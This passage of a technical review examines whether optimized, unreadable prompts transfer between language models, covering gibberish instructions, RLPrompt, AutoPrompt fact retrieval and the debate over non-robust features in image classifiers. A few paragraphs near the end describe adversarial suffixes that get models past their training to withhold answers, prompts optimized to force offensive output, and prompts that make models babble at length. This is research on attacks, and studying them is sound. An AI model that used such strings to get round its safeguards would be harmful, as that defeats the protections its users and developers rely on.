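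The comparison is somewhat unfair because pruning can remove information needed to solve the problem. At 70%, the pruned starfish passage reads "Carly collected7 starfish5 arms each and one seastar arms." It has lost the 14, so the problem can't be solved, while the gibberish version still contains all the numbers. On Llama 3 70B, the shuffled words scored 0.38, better than any pruned version, presumably because shuffling leaves nothing out.

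Pruning can work very well when it removes things the task doesn't need. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025), researchers deleted words from randomly chosen worked examples until the prompt was no longer proper English. The pruned prompts performed as well as those from earlier prompt-optimization methods across various tasks and models. A prompt made entirely of tokens from ordinary text can therefore look unnatural and still work well.

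### Training on gibberish instructions

Duan and colleagues then trained models on gibberish instructions. They started from LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully written pairs of instructions and answers. Many of the instructions were too long for the search, so GPT-4 shortened them. The researchers then found a gibberish version of each shortened instruction, left the answers in plain English, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 70B on the pairs. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same models on the answers paired with the readable short instructions, with random tokens, or with no instructions.

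One evaluation was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4o compares two models' replies to the same request and a correction removes the advantage of longer replies. A win rate of 50% means the models are equally good. The gibberish-trained models had win rates of 49.78% for Llama 3 8B, 47.13% for Gemma and 52.22% for Llama 3 70B against the models trained on readable instructions. These average 49.71%, the figure in the paper's abstract. The results section gives an average of 48.82% without explaining the difference, but both averages are close to a tie.

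A tie is a modest result, however, because models can learn to follow instructions even from training data that contains none. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on LIMA's answers alone, leaving the instructions empty. On the same benchmark, these models won 43.3% (Llama 2 7B) and 43.7% (OLMo 7B) of the time against versions trained on the full pairs, while the base models won 2.4% and 4.7%. Training on answers alone therefore closed most of the gap between a base model and a tie.

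The reason seems to be that pretraining already teaches models which answer belongs to which instruction. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model gave an instruction's own answer a higher probability than another instruction's answer. Base Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. Fine-tuning on answers then mostly teaches the model what kind of text to produce. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports a similar experiment in which models trained without the instructions could still process them.

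Duan and colleagues took the empty-instruction control from this work. They report that both the random and the empty versions did much worse than gibberish on AlpacaEval. Results were more mixed on their other benchmark, MixEval, which combines questions from many existing datasets. The table shows the share of correct answers after each kind of training.

| Model and type of question | Readable | Gibberish | Random | Empty |
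|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 0.545 | 0.552 | 0.563 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3 8B, free-form | 0.583 | 0.554 | 0.445 | 0.467 |
| Gemma 2 9B, multiple choice | 0.607 | 0.623 | 0.585 | 0.582 |
| Gemma 2 9B, free-form | 0.616 | 0.603 | 0.481 | 0.592 |
| Llama 3 70B, multiple choice | 0.721 | 0.707 | 0.635 | 0.611 |
| Llama 3 70B, free-form | 0.809 | 0.799 | 0.631 | 0.662 |

On the large Llama, the gibberish instructions are nearly as good as readable ones, and both are far better than the controls. On multiple-choice questions with the small Llama, the models trained with no instructions or random ones did slightly better than those trained with readable or gibberish ones, so that comparison doesn't show whether gibberish instructions work. Results on single datasets are even noisier. For example, Gemma did best on a set of competition math problems after training on random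 tokens (0.668, compared with 0.490 for readable instructions and 0.410 for gibberish).

The paper also gives an overall average for each model, but it doesn't always fall between the model's scores on the two kinds of question. The gibberish-trained Llama 3 8B has an overall score of 0.547, below both 0.552 and 0.554. The overall averages may include a few very small datasets that Duan and colleagues left out of the table.

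The training tests did not include instructions with their words shuffled. The gibberish instructions are built from the original words, so a model trained on them may just be learning from keywords, and training on shuffled instructions might have produced the same near-tie. The comparison with random tokens shows only that the gibberish is connected with the answers.

Duan and colleagues also tested whether training on gibberish makes a model better at reading it. They made gibberish versions of 1,333 training problems and 654 test problems from GSM8K, and paired each training problem with several worked solutions, which gave 14,886 training examples. They fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and tested them on the gibberish test problems. Average accuracy was 31.8% after training on gibberish problems, 20.6% after readable ones, 14.5% after empty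 ones and 11.9% after random tokens.

They conclude that the strings contain "generalizable unnatural patterns". That is plausible, since one search procedure produced all the strings and they probably share features, such as many code symbols and scattered words. A model could learn to ignore those features. But an ability learned by training on the strings doesn't explain why the strings transfer to models that have never seen any.

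### How models process the strings

Duan and colleagues explain the results in terms of keywords. To find out which tokens matter, they deleted one at a time and measured

I(xᵢ) = ‖h(x) − h(x without xᵢ)‖

where h is the model's final-layer state at the last position, from which it predicts the next token. On Llama 3 8B with the gibberish math passages, tokens that also occur in the original passage tended to score higher than the other tokens. Duan and colleagues conclude that the model picks out the keywords and filters out the rest as noise, which agrees with the division into keywords and fillers found in other gibberish prompts.

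In deletion tests on twins, Melamed and colleagues found a less clear pattern, with final punctuation often mattering most. But the two searches have different goals, since a string from which a model must restore "Carly" practically has to contain that name, while a twin only has to produce similar replies.

Duan and colleagues think the model uses the question to work out how the out-of-order keywords in a gibberish passage fit together. They compared the model's internal states for the gibberish and original passages while adding the question token by token, and found that the states grew more similar, most sharply at words connected with the passage. They infer that the model doesn't understand the gibberish independently of its context, and that a random context might produce quite different behavior.

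The measurement needs a control that the paper doesn't report, which is to compare two unrelated passages followed by the same question. These models read from left to right, so a question can't change the states at the passage's tokens. The comparison presumably uses states at the question's tokens, where both inputs contain the same text. The states for unrelated passages might also become more similar there with each added token.

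Duan and colleagues also converted states from the middle layers into words, as if each layer were the final one. For a passage that says Ruiz receives a monthly salary of $500, the words left in the gibberish were "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives". The converted states included "receives a salary", which they interpret as the model putting the words back in order. But a model that has just read "receives" will often predict "a" next, whatever came before. Next-word prediction could therefore produce this phrase without reconstructing the passage, and the paper gives only two such examples.

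The last piece of evidence comes from a parser, a small program that predicts a sentence's grammatical structure from a model's internal states. The researchers trained it on normal English and ran it on the gibberish about EcoGardens. Part of the resulting parse tree could be read as saying that EcoGardens proceeded with an initiative that launched a sustainable pack. Such a parser produces a tree for any input, and the researchers chose which part to highlight, so this one example is weak evidence.

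### Whether the title's claim holds

The title adapts a phrase from an earlier debate about images that fool classifiers. Duan and colleagues show fairly convincingly that the strings contain information models can use, much of which carries over to other models. They describe the strings as incomprehensible to humans, but they report no test in which people tried to answer the questions. Someone asked which company's stock price rose by 20% could find "GoldMine" in the string quite quickly.

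Their limitations section contains the most relevant experiment. They barred the original tokens from the search and started it without any natural words, and the results were "significantly sub-optimal", though they don't report the scores. If models shared a code that worked independently of readable words, it ought to have shown up here.

Duan and colleagues attribute the failure to the search and expect that a better optimizer would produce strings that are both less natural and more effective. They could be right, because searches of this kind often get stuck, and cold-started twins matched their originals far less well than warm-started ones. But a success under the same ban on the original tokens would not settle the question either, because the ban still allows synonyms and translations, which cold-started searches on Vicuna did find. A convincing demonstration would have to exclude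 those too.

In *Broken Tokens?*, instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their performance on text split into tokens in unusual ways, such as letter by letter. A string such as "collectedthe" may therefore still work as "collected", and "priceungeureau" as "price", even when the prompt is transferred to a model whose tokenizer splits it differently.

### Translating from garbled instructions

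Models can also handle unreadable text that no optimizer produced. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, translation instructions with added errors. They mostly studied the spelling mistakes that real users make. As a stress test, they also swapped, dropped, doubled or replaced characters at random until the instructions were largely illegible. For example, "Translate this from" became "Reaajaky fgo trormm".

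Schmidtová and colleagues read samples of the output and found that models frequently produced valid translations even when each character in the instruction had a 70% chance or more of being altered. They give no success rate. Some models first tried to repair the instruction, and others treated it as a cipher. Llama decoded one as "Fantastical life line gone". Sometimes a model asked for clarification or returned an error message instead of translating. Random character errors lowered translation quality overall, and stronger garbling also made models more likely to answer in the wrong language.

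The garbling left the names of the two languages and the sentence to be translated intact. A prompt with "English", "German" and an English sentence leaves little doubt about the task, and the researchers' minimal prompt, which contains only the language names and the sentence, gave reasonable translations. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that a model capable of a task "recognizes the task based on subtle hints". Random typing errors can't contain a code tuned to any model, so when a garbled instruction still led to a translation, the model probably relied on the readable context.

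## Transfer of prompts optimized for a task or a fixed output

The twins and the gibberish passages each stand in for a particular English text. Researchers have also optimized prompts only to score well on a task or to force a certain output. Transfer is easier to judge for these prompts because the score on the target model measures it directly. Researchers can compare that score with the scores of a human-written prompt and a prompt optimized on the target model.

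### A network that writes prompts

RLPrompt, the method of Deng and colleagues, needs no gradients from the task model, which is the model that receives the prompt. A smaller model, the policy network, writes each prompt one token at a time. It consists of distilGPT-2, a compressed GPT-2 whose 82 million parameters stay fixed, and an inserted block with 3.1 million trainable parameters. The task model reads the prompt together with an input, such as a film review, and its answer determines a reward. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the inserted block to make prompts with high rewards more probable. After training, the researchers discard the policy network and keep the prompt.

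For classification, the prompt sits between the input and a blank, and the model's probabilities for label words such as "great" and "terrible" decide the class. The reward depends on the gap between the correct label and its strongest rival:

gap = P(correct label) − highest P(any other label)

reward = 200 × gap if the gap is positive, 180 × gap if it is negative

If the model gives "great" a probability of 0.6 and "terrible" 0.1 after a positive review, the gap is 0.5 and the reward is 100. If the probabilities are swapped, the reward is −90. The network's reward for a prompt is the average of these rewards over 16 labeled examples per class.

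Deng and colleagues call this a piecewise reward. They designed it because a simpler reward can produce prompts that push the model toward one label whatever the input, as the adversarial triggers of 2019 did. In their tests on two datasets, training found good prompts more consistently with the piecewise reward than without it. They describe a "large sudden increase" for correct answers, but in their formula the two pieces meet at zero and their slopes differ by only 11%.

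Deng and colleagues also adjust for differences in difficulty between inputs. They convert rewards to z-scores by subtracting each sentence's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose three candidate prompts earn rewards of 70, 80 and 90 on an easy sentence and 20, 22 and 24 on a hard one. If the raw rewards were averaged, the easy sentence would almost entirely determine how the prompts compare. With z-scores, the best prompt gets about 1.22 on both sentences. Without this step, training on their text-rewriting task easily collapsed.

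### Why the prompts are unreadable

Like the losses in the gradient searches, these rewards do not measure how readable the prompt is. To test how readability affects performance, Deng and colleagues restricted the network to tokens that GPT-2 ranked among the 20 most likely at each step. The task was to rewrite negative restaurant and shop reviews as positive ones, or the reverse, and an overall score out of 100 combined content preservation, sentiment change and fluency. The restricted network produced prompts like "I love my life (". Its three prompts scored between 46 and 47.4, while the unrestricted ones averaged 61.4.

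Some English prompts work well for this task. Deng and colleagues tried three handwritten prompts, which averaged 53.4, but the best scored 62.3. It introduces some text and then a more positive or more negative rewrite of it. This prompt is much longer than the optimized prompts, which had five tokens. Five tokens may be too few for a readable phrase to specify the task. The fluency penalty on Vicuna caused a similar loss in performance.

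### Accuracy on other models

Deng and colleagues tested transfer mainly on film reviews that are either positive or negative. They optimized two-token prompts on seven models and tried each prompt on all seven. Three of the models belong to the RoBERTa family, which fills in blanks using the text on both sides. The other four are versions of GPT-2, which reads from left to right. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, with a source model in each row and a target model in each column. (The caption of the original heatmap has these the other way round, but its axis labels and the accompanying text both support this reading.)

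| Source | RoBERTa distil | RoBERTa base | RoBERTa large | GPT-2 distil | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa distil | 78.5 | 79.5 | 77.2 | 65.5 | 59.3 | 61.4 | 59.8 |
| RoBERTa base | 71.3 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 67.7 | 75.4 | 83.2 | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa large | 76.8 | 84.6 | 90.7 | 68.8 | 75.9 | 80.9 | 78.8 |
| GPT-2 distil | 73.1 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 72.2 | 75.3 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
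| GPT-2 small | 79.3 | 80.9 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 80.5 | 75.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 74.3 | 79.9 | 90.5 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 82.1 | 85.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.0 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 65.5 | 69.6 | 82.5 | 88.1 |

A prompt averages 82.9% accuracy on the model it was optimized on and 76.4% on the others, where guessing would get about 50%. That loss is much smaller than the twins' loss when they moved between Pythia models, but two-way classification is also a much easier task. A handwritten prompt is a better baseline than guessing. On RoBERTa-large, the handwritten prompt "It was" scored 82.8%, and the prompts from four of the six other models scored higher.

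Prompts also transferred between the two families. Prompts optimized on GPT-2 models scored 5.6 points lower on RoBERTa models, on average, than prompts optimized on the RoBERTa models themselves, a loss no larger than within a family. In the other direction the average loss was 8.7 points, mostly because prompts from the smallest RoBERTa scored only about 60% on three of the GPT-2 models.

### The direction of transfer

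Deng and colleagues report that prompts optimized on large models lose a lot of accuracy on smaller ones, while prompts optimized on small models do as well or better on larger ones. They suggest that large models contain structures that are less present in small ones, and that prompts could be found with less compute on a small model and then used on a large one. Melamed and colleagues concluded the opposite from the Pythia twins, which seemed to transfer best from large models to small ones.

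Both conclusions rest on comparing a prompt's score on the target model with its score on the source model, and small models distort this comparison. The small Pythia models gave low KL divergences throughout, which looked like good transfer. A small classifier, however, has low accuracy with nearly any prompt, which looks like bad transfer. For example, the accuracy of GPT-2 large's prompts falls from 88.1% to 65.5% on distilGPT-2, but distilGPT-2 reached only 72.2% with its own best prompts, so most of the drop is due to distilGPT-2's lower accuracy rather than to transfer.

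As with the twins, it is fairer to compare a transferred prompt with the target model's own prompt. By that measure, prompts lose 6.8 points on average when moved to a larger model of the same family and 4.6 when moved to a smaller one. The difference is small, but it is in the opposite direction to the one Deng and colleagues claim. Their practical advice still holds in part, because prompts from RoBERTa-base lost less than a point on RoBERTa-large and prompts from GPT-2 medium lost 2.6 on GPT-2 large. Prompts from the smallest models lost about 13 points on the large ones in both families.

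On the rewriting task, every optimized prompt beat random tokens on every size of GPT-2. Handwritten prompts in plain English did worse than the optimized ones on the two smallest models, but on the two largest they generally did better than gibberish prompts optimized on another model.

### Words that do most of the work

Deng and colleagues conclude that the structures their prompts activate are largely shared across types of model. An appendix to their paper illustrates some of these structures. Words such as "Absolutely", "Totally", "downright" and "Very" recurred in the prompts for classifying reviews, and words such as "News", "Reports", "Staff" and "Stories" in those for sorting news stories by topic. The researchers call these strong words and say that the models may have learned some patterns that people can understand.

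They then built prompts from these words by hand. The table shows accuracy on the film reviews.

| Words before the blank | RoBERTa large | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|
| downright | 80.6 | 86.7 |
| Really downright | 90.4 | 89.1 |
| Absolutely | 91.7 | 87.8 |
| Absolutely Absolutely | 89.2 | 72.3 |
| Absolutely VERY absolute VERY absolute | 92.7 | 73.8 |

The single word "Absolutely" does about as well on both models as the two-token prompts optimized on each, which scored 90.7% and 88.1%. It works on both because it leads naturally from a review into a verdict, such as the label words "great" and "terrible". This pattern appears many times in the training data of any model trained on English. Repeating the word lowered GPT-2's score by more than 15 points, so the models still differ in how they respond to odd text.

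Some of the prompts contain no such word. For the news stories, "imentariesariesaryary" reached 80% on RoBERTa-large, compared with 76.9% for a handwritten prompt. It would be interesting to compare how well prompts like this transfer with how well those built around "Absolutely" do, but the table of transfer results averages over all of them. Deng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they had not looked closely at the patterns in the learned prompts.

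### Prompts for retrieving facts

Classifying film reviews has only two possible answers, so even a poor prompt can score well. Retrieving facts is harder, since the model has to produce a specific word, such as Florence for Dante's place of birth. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, tested how well prompts for this task transfer between models. They used the AutoPrompt search to find a five-token prompt for each of 41 relations, such as place of birth or manufacturer, on each of 15 models. The models included several versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, BART and T5, and the test set had 25,358 facts.

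Prompts optimized on BERT-base got 50.1% of the facts right on that model, compared with 34.8% for handwritten prompts. They were much less useful on other models. Rakotonirina and colleagues call the overall transfer "quite poor", and it was worst between models of different types.

They then split the search between two models, using the gradients of one (the generator) to propose replacement tokens and the other (the evaluator) to choose among them. With BERT-base as the generator and T5-large as the evaluator, the prompts averaged 29.5% over all 15 models, compared with 26.9% for BERT-base alone and 18.9% for T5-large alone. These averages include BERT-base and T5-large, whereas the table averages the published scores over the other 13 models.

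| Prompts | Average accuracy on the 13 other models |
|---|---|
| Optimized on T5-large | 16.9% |
| Handwritten | 20.5% |
| Optimized on BERT-base | 24.7% |
| BERT-base proposing, T5-large choosing | 27.4% |
| Optimized on each target model itself | 30.7% |

The mixed search closes nearly half of the gap between BERT-base's prompts and prompts made for each target. However, the mixed prompts scored 41.1% on BERT-base itself, nine points less than BERT-base's own prompts. And 27.4% is not a high score, since always answering with the most common object for the relation would get 26.9% over the whole test set, though this requires some knowledge of the right answers. Prompts from T5-large did worse on other models than the sentences people wrote.

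The last row of the table is not an upper limit either. On GPT-2 large, the prompts AutoPrompt optimized on that model scored only 12.9%, while those optimized on BERT-base scored 18.0% and the mixed ones 22.3%. The search evidently worked badly on GPT-2, so a prompt from another model could score higher without being especially good.

Mixing models does not reliably help. When GPT-2 medium replaced T5-large as the evaluator, the average over the 15 models was 27.0%, almost the same as with BERT-base alone. With T5-large as the generator and GPT-2 medium as the evaluator, the average fell to 16.0%, lower than with either model's own prompts. Most of the benefit seems to depend on a good generator, because the evaluator can only choose among the tokens the generator proposes.

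Rakotonirina and colleagues also found that prompts from larger source models lost more performance on other models, with a correlation of 0.6, but had no clear explanation for this. The effects of model size and type are hard to separate here because the largest model was a GPT-2 and most of the smaller ones were of other types.

### What the better-traveling prompts have in common

A single-model search can produce non-words such as "slalomgraphers" by joining pieces of words. Another model's tokenizer may split these differently, so Rakotonirina and colleagues expected prompts made of real words to transfer better. They counted a string as an English word if it occurred at least a thousand times in a large web corpus. By this measure, words made up 82% of the strings in BERT-base's prompts, 86% in the mixed prompts and 99% in the handwritten ones. For a person's place of death, BERT-base's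 prompt was "lland flees exilelessly downtown", and the mixed search found "teaches modelling frescoes downtown in".

The prompts from BERT-base and GPT-2 medium contained even more real words, at 89%, but transferred hardly better than BERT-base's own. Across all six kinds of prompt, the share of real words is still fairly strongly associated with transfer. The three kinds for which BERT-base proposed the tokens have the most real words and transfer best. These results don't show whether the words help or whether BERT-base is a good source for another reason and also happens to propose words.

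Rakotonirina and colleagues also report that the mixed prompts depend less on token order, but the evidence for this is weak. After shuffling, the mixed prompts kept 28% of their accuracy on BERT-base, and BERT-base's own prompts kept 23%. Both kinds of prompt got 11.5% of the facts right after shuffling, so the ratios differ only because the mixed prompts started from a lower score. The ratios also varied by six or seven points from one shuffle to the next, and T5-large's prompts, which transferred badly, kept 36%. The researchers say they cannot tell whether any of these properties causes better transfer.

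The mixed prompts were further in meaning from the handwritten prompts than BERT-base's were. They had also expected the opposite, that the prompts that transfer best would be closer in meaning to the handwritten ones. Closeness in meaning did correlate with accuracy on the source model, at above 0.9 across the six kinds of prompt.

A control experiment with soft prompts shows that transfer depends heavily on using text. Soft prompts tuned on BERT-base got 48% of the facts right on that model, but only 2.3% on RoBERTa-base and 0.01% on the smallest GPT-2, although all three models use embeddings of the same size. Soft prompts transferred better between compressed models and their originals, which probably share much of their embedding space.

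### Gibberish system prompts

Those experiments used models that are small and old by current standards. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, used models as large as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-27B. They looked for system prompts (the standing instructions a chat model receives before the user's question) that were unrelated to the task but still raised the score. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24 candidates about personas, rituals or styles of speech, and a filter removed any that used words related to the task. The researchers tested the rest on training questions, had the model write 24 variations on the best five, and repeated this for three rounds.

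Most of these prompts were readable, but Batorski and colleagues also told the generator to write strings of digits, punctuation and unnatural clusters of consonants, with only enough English to specify the answer format. They tested these prompts on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The table shows their accuracy in percent, along with the best score on the same questions from a standard prompting technique, such as asking the model to think step by step.

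| Target model | Best standard technique | Readable irrelevant prompt | Gibberish prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 36.7 | 32.2 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.0 | 31.9 | 29.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 34.4 | 33.3 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41.1 | 54.4 | 55.2 |

(The paper's own comparison for this test gives the standard techniques lower scores on Llama and OLMo, 28.9 and 25.6, but its main results contain the higher ones used here.)

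Gibberish prompts clearly helped only the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, which gained 14 points. That gain is too large to dismiss, even though the test set seems to have only about 90 questions, making each worth about a point. The smaller models score not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. The gibberish prompts kept a readable instruction about the answer format, which may matter a lot. With the standard techniques, Qwen3.5-27B got between 47% and 83% on the GSM8K math problems, which a model of its size should find easy. With the readable irrelevant prompts it got 92%. Some of the standard prompts may have led to replies that ran too long or that the scoring program could not read. If so, any prompt that reliably produced a clean final answer would look like an improvement, whatever else it contained. Runs with an empty system prompt, or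 with the format instruction alone, would help settle this, but the main results include neither.

The researchers also searched for gibberish that would steer the models in other ways. Gibberish meant to produce wrong answers did better than its readable counterpart on two models and worse on the other two, so their statement that it "matches or exceeds" readable prompts overstates the result. Gibberish could not reliably make a model choose option A. On Qwen3.5-27B, it succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 92% for a direct instruction and almost 100% for a readable but irrelevant prompt.

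They tested transfer with the readable prompts, not the gibberish ones. They tried the prompts found for OLMo on the two smallest models and concluded that the prompts transfer poorly. The table compares the scores with those each small model got from an irrelevant prompt optimized for it.

| Benchmark | Qwen 0.8B, OLMo's prompt | Qwen 0.8B, own prompt | Llama 1B, OLMo's prompt | Llama 1B, own prompt |
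|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 37.8 | 53.2 | 36.5 | 38.7 |
| MATH500 (harder math) | 23.7 | 24.7 | 15.3 | 20.7 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 38.0 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 40.4 |

Apart from Qwen on GSM8K, the losses are small. The scores are far below OLMo's, but the models are also weaker, the same confound as in the comparisons between large and small models above. The small losses don't show good transfer, because even the small models' own prompts beat the best standard technique in only two of the six cases, so there was almost no gain to carry over. A test involving Qwen3.5-27B, where the gain was large, would be more informative, but the transfer table leaves it out.

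Moving a prompt to a different kind of question lowered accuracy much more. OLMo's prompts for MedQA, used on GSM8K, gave 14% accuracy on OLMo itself and 2% or less on the small models. A prompt that asks for the letter of an option would have this effect on questions that need a number, which also suggests that the prompts work partly by specifying the answer format.

### Fixed outputs

Other prompts only have to force one exact output. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* describes a small test on GPT-3 of 100 prompts that had each made GPT-2 produce a particular offensive comment. GPT-3 gave the same first token as GPT-2 for half of the prompts, and its reply was offensive, whatever the wording, for a fifth of them.

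In at least 30 or so cases, then, GPT-3 began its reply with the same token as GPT-2 but the reply was not offensive. The two models agreed on the first token in half the cases, but this is hard to interpret without a control. They would also often agree on the next token after three words of ordinary text, and the researchers do not report how often.

Not all of the prompts were nonsense. The search barred them from sharing tokens with the output, which prevented simple copying, but they could still use words associated with it. When the researchers used the same method to find prompts for the names of US senators, many of the results described the senator or an office the senator had once held. The search also produced more natural prompts on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, than on GPT-2, which has 762 million, although the objective did not reward naturalness in that test. The researchers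 judged naturalness by reading the prompts and by the probability GPT-3 assigned to them.

Adversarial suffixes, strings that get a model to give answers it was trained to withhold, are also optimized for a particular kind of output. Some that attackers found on open models also work on other models, including closed ones, but unevenly, and researchers disagree about why. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) suggests that a model may process such a string as if it were meaningful text of the kind the attacker wants, and describes transfer to other models as an open problem.

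## Whether transfer shows that models share features without human meaning

Several groups have read the transfer of gibberish prompts as a sign that language models share something people can't see. Deng and colleagues wrote of shared structures for prompting. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024) studied gibberish prompts that make a model write at needless length, and found that some also worked on models other than those used to find them. The researchers make a bolder claim than Deng's group, inferring that such a prompt might contain "semantic information that is imperceptible to humans but shared among LLMs".

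The inference starts from a string that people can't read, found by a search on one model. The string has a similar effect on a model that wasn't used in the search, so both models seem to respond to the same property of it. Since people can't read the string, that property would be a non-semantic feature, something a model responds to that isn't part of what the text means to a human reader.

This reasoning can fail if a string that is unreadable as a whole contains readable parts, or if the two models are not independent of each other. The image research that the argument comes from was better protected against both problems.

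### The argument from image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image with changes that are too small for people to notice but make a classifier mislabel it. Other classifiers often mislabel the same image, including ones with a different design. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that this happens because the classifiers have learned the same real patterns, which people can't perceive.

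They define a feature as a function f that gives each image x a number. With only two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after an adversary has made the worst possible small change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if a tiny change to the input can stop it from predicting the label. How furry an animal looks is probably a robust feature, while a faint pixel pattern may predict the label just as well but vanish after a tiny change to the image. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for using features that predict the label, so the classifier learns both kinds.

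Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They changed each training image slightly until this classifier assigned it to a different class.
3. They relabeled the image with that class. To a person, nearly every label in the new training set was wrong.
4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on the mislabeled images.
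5. They tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

They picked the new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, under which, for example, every dog became a cat. They repeated both on a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
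| Changed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The strongest evidence is in the last row, where the classifier scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10. Guessing would score 10%, and a classifier that learned from what people see in these images would score even lower, because it would learn to call dogs cats. The classifier must therefore have learned something true about cats from the invisible changes.

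The random version is weaker evidence. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the changes can bring in faint traces of visible features, and attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy to them. The original group accept this possibility in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), but note that the fixed rule guards against it because the visible features then point to the wrong class.

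To connect this result to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five classifiers of different designs on the images mislabeled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that adversarial examples made for the original classifier fooled most often. This pattern is expected if transfer depends on shared non-robust features, though five designs is a small sample.

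### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that a classifier can also have private quirks, and that a search can be made to find only those. He took one classifier f and ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, trained on the same task from different random starting points. He then looked for a small change to each image x that minimizes

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

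where t is the wrong class and y the right one. The first term is low when f gives the wrong answer, and the second is low when the other ten still give the right one.

The resulting images fooled f 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained classifier into the same mistake only 0.8% of the time. For images made in the standard way, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran also repeated the mislabeling experiment with his own images. The new classifier got 2.5% of ordinary test photographs right, and 75.9% when he scored it against the shifted labels, because it had learned only the visible content, matched to the wrong labels.

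In another demonstration, he trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with some noise in the pixels and a wrong label on one image in ten. A simple classifier could withstand pixel changes of up to 0.9. The network, trained until it fitted nearly all the wrong labels, failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The data had no subtle pattern to learn, so the network's weakness came from memorizing noise.

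Engstrom and colleagues answer that they never claimed all adversarial examples rely on useful features. They also say Nakkiran's result supports their view, since the images that did not transfer were the ones a new classifier learned nothing from. The two sides largely agree that each classifier has quirks of its own and features it shares with others, that a standard search for adversarial examples exploits both, and that transfer helps to tell them apart.

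Nakkiran's criticism of how Ilyas and colleagues define non-robust features is harder to answer. He argues that every dataset has such features under their definition, because for any robust feature one can write down a fragile one that agrees with it on all the data. The idea of a non-semantic feature has the same weakness, because almost any property of a string could count as one. Experiments therefore have to show that models use the property.

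### What does not carry over to prompts

The image experiments had two safeguards that the prompt experiments lack. First, each image was changed so little that its visible content stayed the same and could not explain the new label. A prompt search can replace every token, and nothing stops it from adding content that people can recognize. Second, the image classifiers were trained separately from scratch, though on the same images, whereas some language models are derived from others or were trained on their replies.

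Duan and colleagues' training experiment has no such safeguard, because their gibberish instructions kept many of the original words and the answers fitted those words. A test closer to the fixed rule would use strings whose readable words are about one subject, such as soil, but which make the source model answer about another, such as stars. If those strings also made other models write about stars, the readable words could not be the reason.

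Nakkiran's test could also be adapted to prompts by searching for a twin that works on Vicuna but has no effect on other models. If such twins were easy to find, then twins could work without using anything the models share, and the transfer of ordinary twins would need a separate explanation. If the search failed, reproducing the replies would seem to require shared features, whether readable or not. Apparently no one has tried either experiment with prompts.

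### Four explanations and what they predict

At least four explanations could account for the transfer of gibberish prompts.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable words survive the search | The readable words alone transfer about as well as the whole string | Try the words alone, in their order in the string |
| The models share ancestry or training data | Related models respond alike and unrelated models don't | Compare similar target models that learned from different data |
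| The models split text into the same fragments | Transfer falls when the tokenizer changes | Train two models on the same data with different tokenizers |
| The models share non-semantic features | Transfer persists between unrelated models without readable words | Ban the original words, their synonyms and their translations from the search |

These explanations can all be partly true. Shared training data and shared non-semantic features are especially hard to separate, because models would presumably learn such features from data. The claim by Ilyas and colleagues is about separate samples of the same kind of data, so a useful test is whether a string also works on a model trained on different text of a similar kind. If it works only on models that saw the same documents or descend from the same weights, it may exploit a quirk of those documents or weights.

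### Surviving words

This explanation has the most evidence. Shuffled English words recover a good part of the accuracy that gibberish passages achieve, and Rakotonirina and colleagues recall that the fact-retrieval prompts that transferred best contained more English words. The garbled translation instructions of Schmidtová and colleagues also support this explanation.

The readable words in a gibberish twin may not fully explain why it transfers, since the gibberish passages did better than shuffled words and the readable words are not always the ones that matter most.

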